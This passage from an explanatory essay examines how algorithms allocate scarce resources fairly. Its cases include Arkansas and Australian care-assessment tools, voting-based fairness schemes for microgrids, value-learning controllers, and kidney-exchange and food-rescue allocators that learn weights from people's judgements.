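In Arkansas, the dispute was over hours of home care. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, pays for carers to help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to assess how many hours each person should get, but in January 2016 the state began to calculate the hours from a standard assessment, using a method called Resource Utilization Groups. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved its new care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool.

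Seven recipients sued a year later. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours of help by an average of 43%, equivalent to going from 40 hours a week to about 23, and that the remaining hours would not meet their needs. The 43% is the plaintiffs' own figure and does not describe all of the roughly 8,800 people in the programme. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system.

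The litigation then turned on procedure and did not settle how much care a disabled person should receive. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule, because the department had not given the public adequate notice. A week later he had to order it to stop again, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The department issued an emergency rule, and Griffen held it in contempt of court. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in 2019. In a dissent that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department appeared to have got around Griffen's ruling by going to the legislature.

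Federal officials ruled out the simplest remedy, which was to let a nurse correct a bad result. One of them told the state in an email that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours" and that the federal government would not approve any method based on professional discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The state had a good reason for wanting an objective method. Two nurses may give the same person different hours of care, and those hours should not depend on which nurse visits. But people who give the same answers to a questionnaire may still need different amounts of help, and a formula that relies only on the answers will give them the same hours. As a compromise, the state could have let the algorithm's figure stand unless a nurse gave written reasons for changing it. It could also have required a person to review each case before anyone lost more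 than a tenth of their hours, which would have caught cuts as large as the plaintiffs described.

An artificial moral agent might have supplied judgement without the variation between nurses, but it would have needed to know how each person lived, who else was at home and what went undone on a bad day. A nurse can learn this on a visit, so the state would have been building a machine to replace judgement it already had. If the state only wanted to spend less on care, no improvement to the algorithm would have met the plaintiffs' objection.

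Australia has since tried something similar nationwide. Since November 2025, its Support at Home programme has funded care for older people at eight levels, from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then determines the applicant's funding level, and another determines their priority in the queue. An error of one level can change an applicant's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

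Assessors cannot change the classification, even if they are sure it is wrong. The aged-care writer Liao explains that early guidance had promised them an override, but the override was removed before the tool went live. A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove it was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. In The Medical Republic's account of the hearing, *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asks officials what the point of the assessors is.

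In an email that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, officials note that "assessment delegates" decide each person's classification but must follow the methods laid down in the rules. The rules give delegates no power to depart from the algorithm's answer, so their decision is little more than a formality.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a highly critical report in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had run the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers lead to results. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* recounts one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

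It is unclear how often the algorithm is wrong, because the Ombudsman did not test its clinical accuracy. Complaints have risen, and about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment while the Ombudsman was still investigating, the Hindustan Times reported. Neither fact establishes an error rate, since some complaints may be mistaken and some people with good grounds never complain. The requests show that Australia had an appeal route, but applicants often did not know the reasons for their score, and the person who had met them and could see the mistake had no power to fix it.

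The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited funds consistently and equitably. It cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had tested earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. The tool may also have a proxy problem. According to the Hindustan Times article, the designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, and no public evidence shows whether the resulting levels of care produce good outcomes.

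The department published information about the classification algorithm in October 2026, and the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The Ombudsman wants the law to go further and let assessors substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. In November, a parliamentary committee also called for an override, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

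An override is much easier to provide than a machine with moral judgement, and it might have been enough for the woman with the neurological illness. It helps less when the algorithm makes no obvious error but allocates less than the assessor thinks her client deserves. If funds are limited, as the department says, each increase leaves less for people she has never met. An assessor who sees one client at a time is badly placed to weigh their claims against each other, so even a system with an override needs someone to write a rule for comparing them.

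## Can principles of fairness be written into a controller?

The simplest rule of that kind is a guaranteed minimum. In the earlier example, A and B share ten units, and A gains 2 from each unit while B gains 1. If the designer guarantees B three units and has the allocator maximise the total benefit with the rest, A gets the other seven. A then gains 14 and B gains 3, so the total falls from 20 to 17 and the price of fairness is 15%.

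A guarantee is a constraint, and it behaves differently from a weight in the objective function. If the designer multiplies B's benefits by 1.5 and maximises the weighted total, B still gets nothing, because a unit counts for 2 with A and only 1.5 with B. With a multiplier of 2.5, B gets all ten units. Under proportional fairness, changing the weights shifts the allocation gradually, and weights of 7 and 3 divide ten units exactly as the guarantee does. But the two methods give different results when the supply changes.

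| Units available | Units to A and B with three guaranteed to B | Units to A and B with weights of 7 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 and 3 | 14 and 6 |
| 10 | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 3.5 and 1.5 |
| 2 | Impossible | 1.4 and 0.6 |

The guarantee protects B in a moderate shortage by leaving A with less, and gives B no share of a surplus. In a severe shortage no allocation can meet the guarantee, so a controller with no further rule would have no permitted option. The Texas operators were in roughly that position when they could not keep everyone's outage short.

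With a priority list, designers decide in advance which claims take precedence. Suppose the town's list puts the hospital first, then districts with electric heating, then everyone else. Northside loses power whether Southside has 4,000 heated homes or 40, because no number of claims lower on the list can outweigh one above it. Such strict priority is easy to defend for the hospital but harder for most other things. Operators can apply a list in seconds, but the same people lose power every time. The council could move a district up the list after each cut, but the order would then depend on both the need for heat and equal treatment over time, and somebody would have to decide how to combine these two principles.

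### Claims, points and votes

Jeremy Pitt, an engineer at Imperial College London, has developed a way to combine such principles as part of what he calls computational justice. His method draws on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who in 1966 listed seven grounds on which people claim a share of something: equality, need, productive contribution, effort, usefulness to society, supply and demand, and ability. Rescher thought none of them was adequate alone and that justice meant treating people according to all their legitimate claims. That leaves open which claims are legitimate in a given case, and what to do when they conflict.

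*Distributive Justice*, a lecture on the method by Pitt and Mertzani (2024), treats each claim as a voter that ranks all the members of a group. Members earn points for their place in each ranking under the Borda count voting system. With three members, first place is worth 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1. The controller multiplies each claim's points by the claim's weight, adds up each member's total and queues the members from highest to lowest. It then meets each member's request in full, in that order, until the supply runs out.

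Suppose the members are three households, a, b and c. The household that has received the least so far comes first under the equality claim, and the one whose solar panels have supplied the most comes first under the contribution claim.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for equality | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Points for need | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Points for contribution | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
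| Total with 0.7 on need, 0.15 on each other claim | 2.15 | 1.45 | 2.40 |

Equal weights produce the queue a, b, c. The heavier weight on need changes it to c, a, b. If each household asks for five units and there are ten to share, the first queue leaves c without power and the second leaves b without. Household a gets its five units because it isn't last in either queue, even though it comes first on only one claim.

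The points record only the order of the households. Household c earns the same 3 points for need whether somebody there depends on a ventilator or the house is only one degree colder than a's. A designer could treat the ventilator as a constraint and use the claims for everything else, but the points would still not show the size of smaller differences in need.

In Pitt's scheme, the member households vote on the weights after each round, so designers do not have to fix them. Each household gives the most points to the claim under which it ranked highest, and splits points evenly between claims under which it ranked the same. Household a gives 3 points to equality and 1.5 to each of the other claims. Household b gives 3 to contribution, 2 to equality and 1 to need, while c gives 3 to need and 1.5 to each of the others. Equality ends up with 6.5 points, contribution with 6 and need with 5.5.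 The average is 6, so the weight on equality goes up and the weight on need, which favours the neediest household, goes down.

The equality claim partly makes up for this, since a household that gets nothing in one round moves up the equality ranking in the next. In simulations, Pitt and Mertzani compared changeable weights with fixed weights, random allocation and rationing. Changeable weights were the only method that kept the system going and also benefited the members who obeyed its rules. Members' totals over time were also more equal than under fixed weights or rationing, although single rounds were often quite unequal. That may be acceptable for charging electric cars, but it is harder to accept for heating, because extra electricity in March is little use to someone who went without heat in January.

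### Rules that keep a shared supply going

The idea that members should vote on the rules comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Game theorists had predicted that people who share a limited resource would each take as much as they could until it ran out. Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere that had avoided this by making and enforcing their own rules. She compared them with communities that had failed and derived eight principles for institutions that last.

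Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned the first six into logic that a computer can run:

1. The group defines clearly who may use the resource.
2. Its rules for supplying and taking the resource suit local conditions.
3. The people whom the rules affect help to choose and change them.
4. Monitors are members themselves or answer to the members.
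5. Penalties for breaking the rules are graduated.
6. Members have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.

Ostrom's seventh principle is that outside authorities do not challenge the group's right to run its own affairs. Pitt and colleagues satisfied it by including no outside authorities in their simulation. They postponed the eighth, which concerns small institutions nested within larger ones.

The controller uses the Event Calculus, a logic that represents how events make facts start or stop being true. A vote at noon might start a period in which the group rations its electricity, and a later vote might end it. The controller can then work out who is a member at any moment, who has the power to allocate and which method applies. An auditor with a record of the events could do the same afterwards, which nobody could easily have done with Australia's aged-care scores.

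Pitt and colleagues consider it more important for such a system to last than to find the best allocation at any one moment. Suppose a neighbourhood's shared battery can supply 100 units a day for 30 days before it wears out, or 50 units a day for a year. The first policy supplies twice as much per day but only 3,000 units in all, while the second supplies 18,250. Endurance also depends on the members, because a system will not last if people cheat or leave, however well it allocates resources.

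Pitt and colleagues conclude from their simulations that Ostrom's principles are both necessary and sufficient for electronic institutions to endure. That is a strong conclusion to draw from artificial societies, which they distinguish from models of human societies that use real data. An institution can also last for decades while treating some of its members badly, particularly if they have nowhere else to go, like a Southside tenant who can hardly leave the electricity grid. According to the abstract of a talk at ICS-FORTH, a Greek research institute, rules people have agreed on may still distribute resources unfairly, so it proposes building Rescher's claims into Ostrom's framework.

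### A trial with generators

Torrent-Fontbona, López and colleagues applied the method to a small simulated electricity network in *Self-Organising Energy Demand Allocation through Canons of Distributive Justice in a microgrid*. The claimants were fuel cells, solar plants, wind turbines and batteries, and the scarce resource was demand for their electricity. Each generator first received enough demand to cover its guaranteed minimum output. The remaining demand then went to the generators in queue order, each receiving as much as it requested until none was left.

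The study used six of Rescher's seven claims, leaving out ability, and turned them into nine rankings. One equality ranking favoured generators that had received the fewest turns, for instance, and the contribution ranking favoured those that had delivered what they promised. Usefulness to society covered low carbon emissions and time spent coordinating the network. After each simulated hour, the generators voted on the rankings, and the weights changed by this formula:

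new weight = old weight × (1 + (points for this ranking − average points) / total points)

If the three households used it, their first vote would raise the weight on equality from 0.333 to 0.343 and lower the weight on need to 0.324. Each vote changes the weights only slightly, and the changes accumulate.

Each simulation lasted 1,000 hours. One network had eight generators of equal capacity, and the other had eleven, including a fuel cell with ten times the capacity of any other. Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues compared their method with one rule that considered only equality of turns and another that considered only reliability. They also tried quotas that reserved half or three-quarters of demand for green generators where possible.

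The equality rule produced the most equal profits when all the generators were the same size, but the mixed method did better when there was a giant fuel cell. The reliability rule left the least demand unmet, by having the fuel cells produce nearly all they could. As a result, the other generators' satisfaction fell below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and carbon emissions were higher. The mixed method had the lowest emissions but was less reliable, because it relied more on sun and wind. Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues accept that a method designed for a single goal will usually beat theirs at that goal, but they argue that theirs copes better when circumstances change.

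In the network of equal generators, a green quota led the generators to put more weight on reliability, which worked against the solar and wind plants that the quota was meant to help. The study treats this as robustness against outside interference, but a government that had imposed the quota to cut emissions might reasonably see it as obstruction. The quota survived because it was a constraint, which the allocator satisfied before sharing out the rest of the demand. If it had been one more weighted claim, the members could have voted its weight down. A town that wants to protect people on ventilators should therefore not leave that protection to a vote on weights.

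### Needs that are hard to check

The microgrid study assumes that generators report their limits honestly and that monitoring them costs nothing. Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues point out that a generator could cheat by reporting the output it wants as its minimum, so that the guarantee covers all of it. Households could also overstate their minimums, and if enough did, the guarantees would exceed the supply.

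Need is particularly easy to misrepresent because the controller cannot observe it. The study estimates need from a satisfaction score, which rises when a generator gets roughly what it requested and falls otherwise. With an adjustment rate of 0.2, a score of 0.5 would rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.4. The generators with the lowest scores rank as the neediest. Among households, this could reward exaggeration. Someone who needs five units but asks for eight would often get less than they asked for, and would therefore look needier than a neighbour who asked for five and got them.

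Pitt and Mertzani use average past demand instead, and give priority to the members who have asked for the least. This removes much of the incentive to exaggerate, but past demand is a poor measure of need in the town. A Southside home with electric heating and a ventilator would rank behind a Northside home with a gas fire.

Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues suggest discouraging false reports with an extra ranking based on the gap between a generator's minimum and maximum, since a cheat would report no gap. But an honest household may also have little flexibility, because a ventilator needs the same power all night. Medical certificates would be a better check, although they cost money and reveal private information. The records would still omit people who never applied for one, much as Stanford's residents were missing a location.

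### A separate judge for each value

Rémy Chaput, a computer scientist who worked in Lyon, took a different approach in his doctoral thesis, simulating a neighbourhood in which homes, offices and a school share a small power plant. Each building has solar panels, a battery and its own controller, which decides every hour how much electricity to use, store, give to the neighbourhood, or trade with the national grid. The controllers use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, receive a numerical reward for each and gradually favour those that bring higher rewards.

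*Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, a chapter of the thesis, sets out four moral values. An action is good if it makes the building's occupants more comfortable, makes comfort more equal across the neighbourhood or avoids trading with the national grid. It is bad if it costs the occupants too much. A separate program, called a judging agent, represents each value.

Another chapter, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, explains how the judgments become rewards. In one example, buying up to 100 watts from the national grid is moral and buying more is immoral. The judging agent classifies each part of an action as moral, immoral or neutral, then divides the number of moral parts by the total number of moral and immoral parts. One moral and two neutral parts give a score of 1, while one moral and two immoral parts give a score of 1/3. If two judging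 agents give these scores, the controller's reward is their average, 2/3.

Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) report that the controllers learned to follow such rules in simulation, even when the rules changed. Because the rules are written out, residents could object, for example, that the environmental rule discourages buying from the national grid even on a windy night, when its electricity may be very clean. Chaput adapted the values from earlier research on smart grids without asking residents, and accepts that a real system would need a wider discussion.

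Averaging the scores can also hide the complete sacrifice of one value. An action that scores 1 on comfort and 0 on equality earns the same reward as one that scores 0.5 on both. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, Chaput therefore keeps the four scores separate. The user sets a minimum for each value, as a percentage of the best possible score. If at least one available action meets all the minimums, the controller acts without asking the user. Otherwise it treats the situation as a dilemma and offers a short list of actions. The user picks one and specifies the conditions, such as the time of day and the available supply, under which the controller should repeat that choice.

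Chaput prefers this to asking users for weights, because a weight's effect is hard to predict. In the example of the three households, let the other two claims share the remaining weight equally. Raising the weight on need from a third to 0.42 then leaves the queue unchanged, but raising it to 0.44 moves c ahead of b and gives c all five units it asked for.

He tested the system with himself as the only user. Although he had set the minimums so high that every hour counted as a dilemma, he had to make only 42 choices over 10,000 simulated hours, most of them in the first 50. The controller applied those choices to everything else. But he knew exactly how the system worked, and he expects the interface to confuse ordinary users. If the minimums were set too low, the controller would settle conflicts that the user would have wanted to see.

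The user's choice is also limited to what the controller has learned to do. In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin tried twenty random sets of weights on the four values. Every set led to a nearly perfect score on at least one value, but the environmental scores all stayed around 0.2 out of 1, so a resident who cared most about the environment would have had little to choose from. The researchers suggest that the controllers had not explored enough possible actions.

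Chaput recognises that nobody wants to get up at three in the morning to settle a dilemma, so he suggests the controller could take a default action and ask for the user's preference later. That works for a household's routine consumption. But when the town's grid is about to collapse, the default action determines who loses power, and a preference expressed the next morning can only affect future shortages.

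His users also make choices for their own buildings, but those choices affect other people. A user who chooses comfort over equality is settling a conflict with the neighbours in the user's own favour. Pitt's scheme gives the neighbours a vote, but a majority can then reduce the weight given to the neediest household's claim. A controller for both Northside and Southside has no single user to consult, and in a vote the side with 9,000 homes would defeat the side with 4,000.

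All the experimental results here come from simulations, which leave out much of what makes shortages difficult. The microgrid study ignores some of the network's physical limits, and none of the simulated households could fall ill. An electricity company could run a more demanding test without putting anyone at risk. It could feed meter readings from past shortages into a controller disconnected from the switches, then compare the controller's choices with what the operators did and who came to harm. This would reveal missing data and rules that took too long to apply, but it would not determine how much weight need should have against contribution. Residents may not be able to put a number on that weight either, but many could probably tell the company which of two allocations from a past shortage was worse.

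## Can a controller learn values from people's judgements?

If the electricity company collected thousands of these comparisons from residents, a computer could work out how much weight each consideration must have to explain the residents' choices. Researchers have tried versions of this idea for allocating kidneys, distributing surplus food and guiding robots that remind patients to take their medicine. The projects differ mainly in whom the researchers asked and how they turned the answers into a rule.

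### Weights from paired choices

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend willing to donate one that turns out to be incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade. If Ann's brother can give to Bob, and Bob's wife can give to Ann, both patients get a transplant. Swaps can involve three or four pairs at once, and a large pool has too many possible combinations to check by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use software. Most exchanges also give some patients extra weight when choosing matches. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) criticized committees for often setting these weights ad hoc, and tried to get them from the public instead.

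The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty people said age ought to count and ten said it ought not to, though the question had given age as an example, which probably raised its total. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, came next with 53 for and 5 against, followed by general health with 44 for and 9 against. Only 18 people named dependants, so the researchers kept the top three attributes.

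Freedman and colleagues then gave each attribute two values. An imaginary patient was either 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

To turn the 8,092 choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats every comparison as a contest. Each patient i has a score pᵢ, and the probability that someone chooses i over j is:

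P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

In one illustration, 100 people compare each pair among patients a, b and c. Sixty-three choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. If a's score is 1, the best-fitting scores are about 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. The model predicts that 1/(1 + 0.57), or 64%, will choose a over b, 71% will choose a over c, and 59% will choose b over c. These predictions don't match the answers exactly because the model has only two free numbers to fit three results. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling all the scores wouldn't change the predictions.

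The real survey produced these scores:

| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

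A patient's score in the table reflects how widely people agree on a choice, not how much is at stake in it. Freedman and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the patient at the top matters four times as much as the one below. If 99 people out of 100 would give a kidney to whichever patient stood to live a month longer, that patient's score would be 99 times the other's, even though only a month of life was at stake.

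Also, nobody in the survey had chosen between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another. The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, treating all patients alike. It then makes that number a constraint and maximizes the sum of the recipients' scores.

The size of the scores can still matter in a single decision. Suppose one combination would help the patients in the second, third and fourth rows of the table, whose scores add up to 0.409, and another would help one patient from the top row and two from the bottom, whose scores add up to 1.006. The software would pick the second combination, though it would pick the first if the scores were evenly spaced in the same order. But when Freedman and colleagues tried evenly spaced scores in their simulations, the results hardly changed, so such conflicts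 were presumably rare.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times over, with and without the scores. The software matched about 62% of patients either way. Without the scores, every kind of patient had roughly that chance, but with them, patients from the top row found a match nearly twice as often as patients from the bottom row. The change affected almost entirely pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood would have had a much lower chance of a match, while the chances of an easily matched patient of the same age and habits would have barely changed. The scores only broke ties, but ties were common enough in this pool to decide many patients' prospects.

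Freedman and colleagues wanted to show that the method works technically, and they don't recommend using these scores in a hospital. They say a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, and should give whoever makes the judgements information such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### A principle from agreed cases

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, use the judgements of ethicists instead of the public, and only in cases where the ethicists agree. They expect a good deal of agreement because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. A program called GenEth then derives a general principle from the agreed cases.

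For each possible action, the method uses a whole number to represent how far it satisfies or violates each duty. One of their examples is a car that can take over from its driver. If the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on a clear road, the scores are:

| | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take control | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
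| Leave driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The agreed verdict is that the car should take control. From this, GenEth learns that doing two points better on staying in lane can justify doing two points worse on autonomy. In another case, the driver is speeding towards a hospital with a passenger, and the verdict is that the car should leave the driver alone. In this case, doing better on autonomy and preventing harm justifies doing worse on keeping to the speed limit.

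GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it prefers every action to every other. It then tightens the principle until it agrees with all the verdicts and with none of their opposites. Six driving cases gave a principle with five clauses, and an action is preferable to another if it meets any one of them:

1. It does at least one point better at staying in lane.
2. It does at least one point better at preventing a collision.
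3. It does at least one point better at preventing imminent harm.
4. It does at least one point better on the speed limit and no more than one point worse on imminent harm.
5. It does no more than one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm.

To choose an action, the machine scores each available one against its duties, ranks them by the principle and carries out one from the top group. Anderson and Anderson built a prototype with a small humanoid robot that reminded people to take their medicine. An overseer told it how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The duty scores then changed as time passed, so a reminder that could wait at noon might come first by the evening.

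If two cases contradict each other, with identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth prompts the ethicist for an overlooked duty or a finer scale for an existing one. An electricity company could use such contradictions to discover that residents were reacting to something missing from its records, such as whether a district had already lost power that week.

Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases leave gaps. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, whereas the automatic control would have stayed in the lane and hit her. Taking control is preferable by clause 1 because it does better at staying in lane, but leaving the driver in control is preferable by clause 3 because it does better at preventing harm. A seventh case would fix the problem, but somebody has to think of it before the situation occurs on the road.

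Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and treatment decisions. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases that GenEth had learned from, so the test is weaker evidence about new situations than the total suggests. On every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program. They disagreed with it most over whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment.

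Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus. Under that rule, the town's controller could learn to prioritise a ventilator over a porch light, but not whether 4,000 cold homes outweigh 9,000 dark ones, since ethicists are unlikely to agree about that. Learning from people's judgements therefore looks better suited to finding an allocator's constraints than to choosing its objective function.

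### Models that vote

The people affected by an allocator can also build it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and one staff member sometimes handled more than 100 donations in a day. A fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because staff tended to remember the places they had used recently.

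The researchers worked with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant chose which recipient should get a donation in 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. The recipients differed in eight factors, including the volunteer's travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each factor.

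Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and most then answered more comparisons so that the program could update its estimate. Each of the fifteen later saw their rule side by side with the model the program had learned from their answers, along with the cases in which the two disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

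For some people, the two methods brought out different values. One staff member's written rule favoured poor areas, while her answers to the comparisons favoured short drives, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She decided that the model learned from her answers was more realistic. A shelter director kept his written rule, although it predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought that policy should come from principles, not case-by-case reactions. A researcher who had used only one of the methods would have recorded a view that one of these two people did not choose.

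When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count, the voting system that Pitt uses for competing claims. The participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member's model had about five times as many votes as each recipient's.

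Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the staff had made. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The index was 68 for the staff's choices and 42 for the algorithm's. Under the algorithm, the half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%, and more food went to poor areas. The typical journey was also shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

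The charity had worried that fairness would mean longer drives, but the algorithm made allocations fairer and drives shorter. It could do both because the staff's allocations had been wasteful as well as unequal. An allocator that already made the best use of its volunteers would have faced a trade-off between fairness and driving distance.

Old records also cannot show whether volunteers would have accepted the new journeys. In practice, the software recommends twelve organisations and a member of staff chooses one, so staff habits could bring back some of the inequality.

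### Whose judgements to use

The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that most clients don't know how donations reach a pantry and that the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations represented them. A pantry manager may represent her clients well but is less able to represent hungry people whom no pantry serves. All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers, and they planned to recruit more widely.

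Different groups give different answers about how to allocate organs. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred different allocation policies. In another study it cites, kidney specialists tended to put medical factors first and wanted to leave social questions to policymakers. The choice of whom to ask can therefore largely determine the answer.

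The choice of where to ask people can also change the values a controller learns. The Moral Machine was an online survey in which people around the world decided whom a driverless car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. People in many East Asian countries had a much weaker preference for saving the young over the old than people elsewhere did. Freedman's participants mentioned age more than any other attribute, so a kidney exchange that asked the same questions in Japan might well end up with different scores.

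The town has this problem on a small scale. Northside residents would outnumber Southside residents in a random sample, as in a vote, and everyone sampled would have something to gain from the result. The company could hide the districts' names, but residents would recognise a choice between electric heating and gas. It could instead ask people in another town, who have no stake, but they would know less about what a night without heating is like in Southside.

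### Answers that change

Even the right people may answer the same question differently at different times. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who compared imaginary kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and much smaller study, had also found that people were less consistent when they thought a comparison was difficult.

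That is a problem for an allocator, because its designer most needs guidance on the difficult comparisons. If seven factors favour one patient and only one favours the other, the designer has little need for a survey to choose between them.

The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish disagreement from indecision. When 63 of 100 answers favour patient a over patient b, the model gives the same scores whether 63 people firmly prefer a and 37 firmly prefer b, or everyone is wavering. In the first case a minority firmly objects to choosing a, while in the second people find the two patients nearly equal and might all accept a coin toss.

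Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict each person's choices. One type had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent. So if models voted on people's behalf, as in Pittsburgh, those who found the questions hard would be represented least accurately. A small language model trained on everyone's pooled answers did worse than the individual models for both consistent and inconsistent participants.

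Changes of mind are not always errors. Some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have become tired, in which case their early answers are better evidence of what they value, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better. Engineers can handle either case, for example by giving recent answers more weight or treating inconsistencies as noise, but they can't tell from the choices alone which technique to use. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

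People's reasons for their judgements often don't fit the usual formulas. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation, and ten described thresholds or similar rules. Someone might think that a patient's drinking is irrelevant up to two drinks a day and serious beyond that. A model that adds up weighted factors would count the first drink against the patient as much as the third. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of some of their judgements. Seventeen wanted any use of AI in these decisions to be cautious, with substantial human oversight.

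### Minorities and forbidden reasons

Suppose the company's survey is perfect, and that 60% of residents consistently think it worse to cut off Northside while 40% consistently think it worse to cut off Southside. The scores are then 0.6 for keeping Northside's power on and 0.4 for keeping Southside's. A controller that always follows the higher score will cut off Southside in every shortage, just as it would if every resident favoured Northside. Choosing at random, with a 60% chance of keeping Northside's power on and a 40% chance of keeping Southside's, would give the minority some influence. But if the cold in Southside is life-threatening, its tenants need more than a 40% chance of keeping their heating, however many residents disagree.

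Prejudice is another reason not to treat a majority as decisive. Freedman and colleagues point out that people's judgements show racial and gender bias, including bias that they reject. Their software could not learn a preference about race from the comparisons because the patients' descriptions did not mention race. Lee and colleagues likewise withheld the recipients' addresses and did not say which organisations were shelters, because participants might have used these details to guess the clients' race or sex.

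Leaving out an attribute does not always remove its effects, as with the health-care software that predicted costs. In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues give the example of ranking patients for kidneys by general health, which could push poorer people down the list because poverty tends to bring more illnesses.

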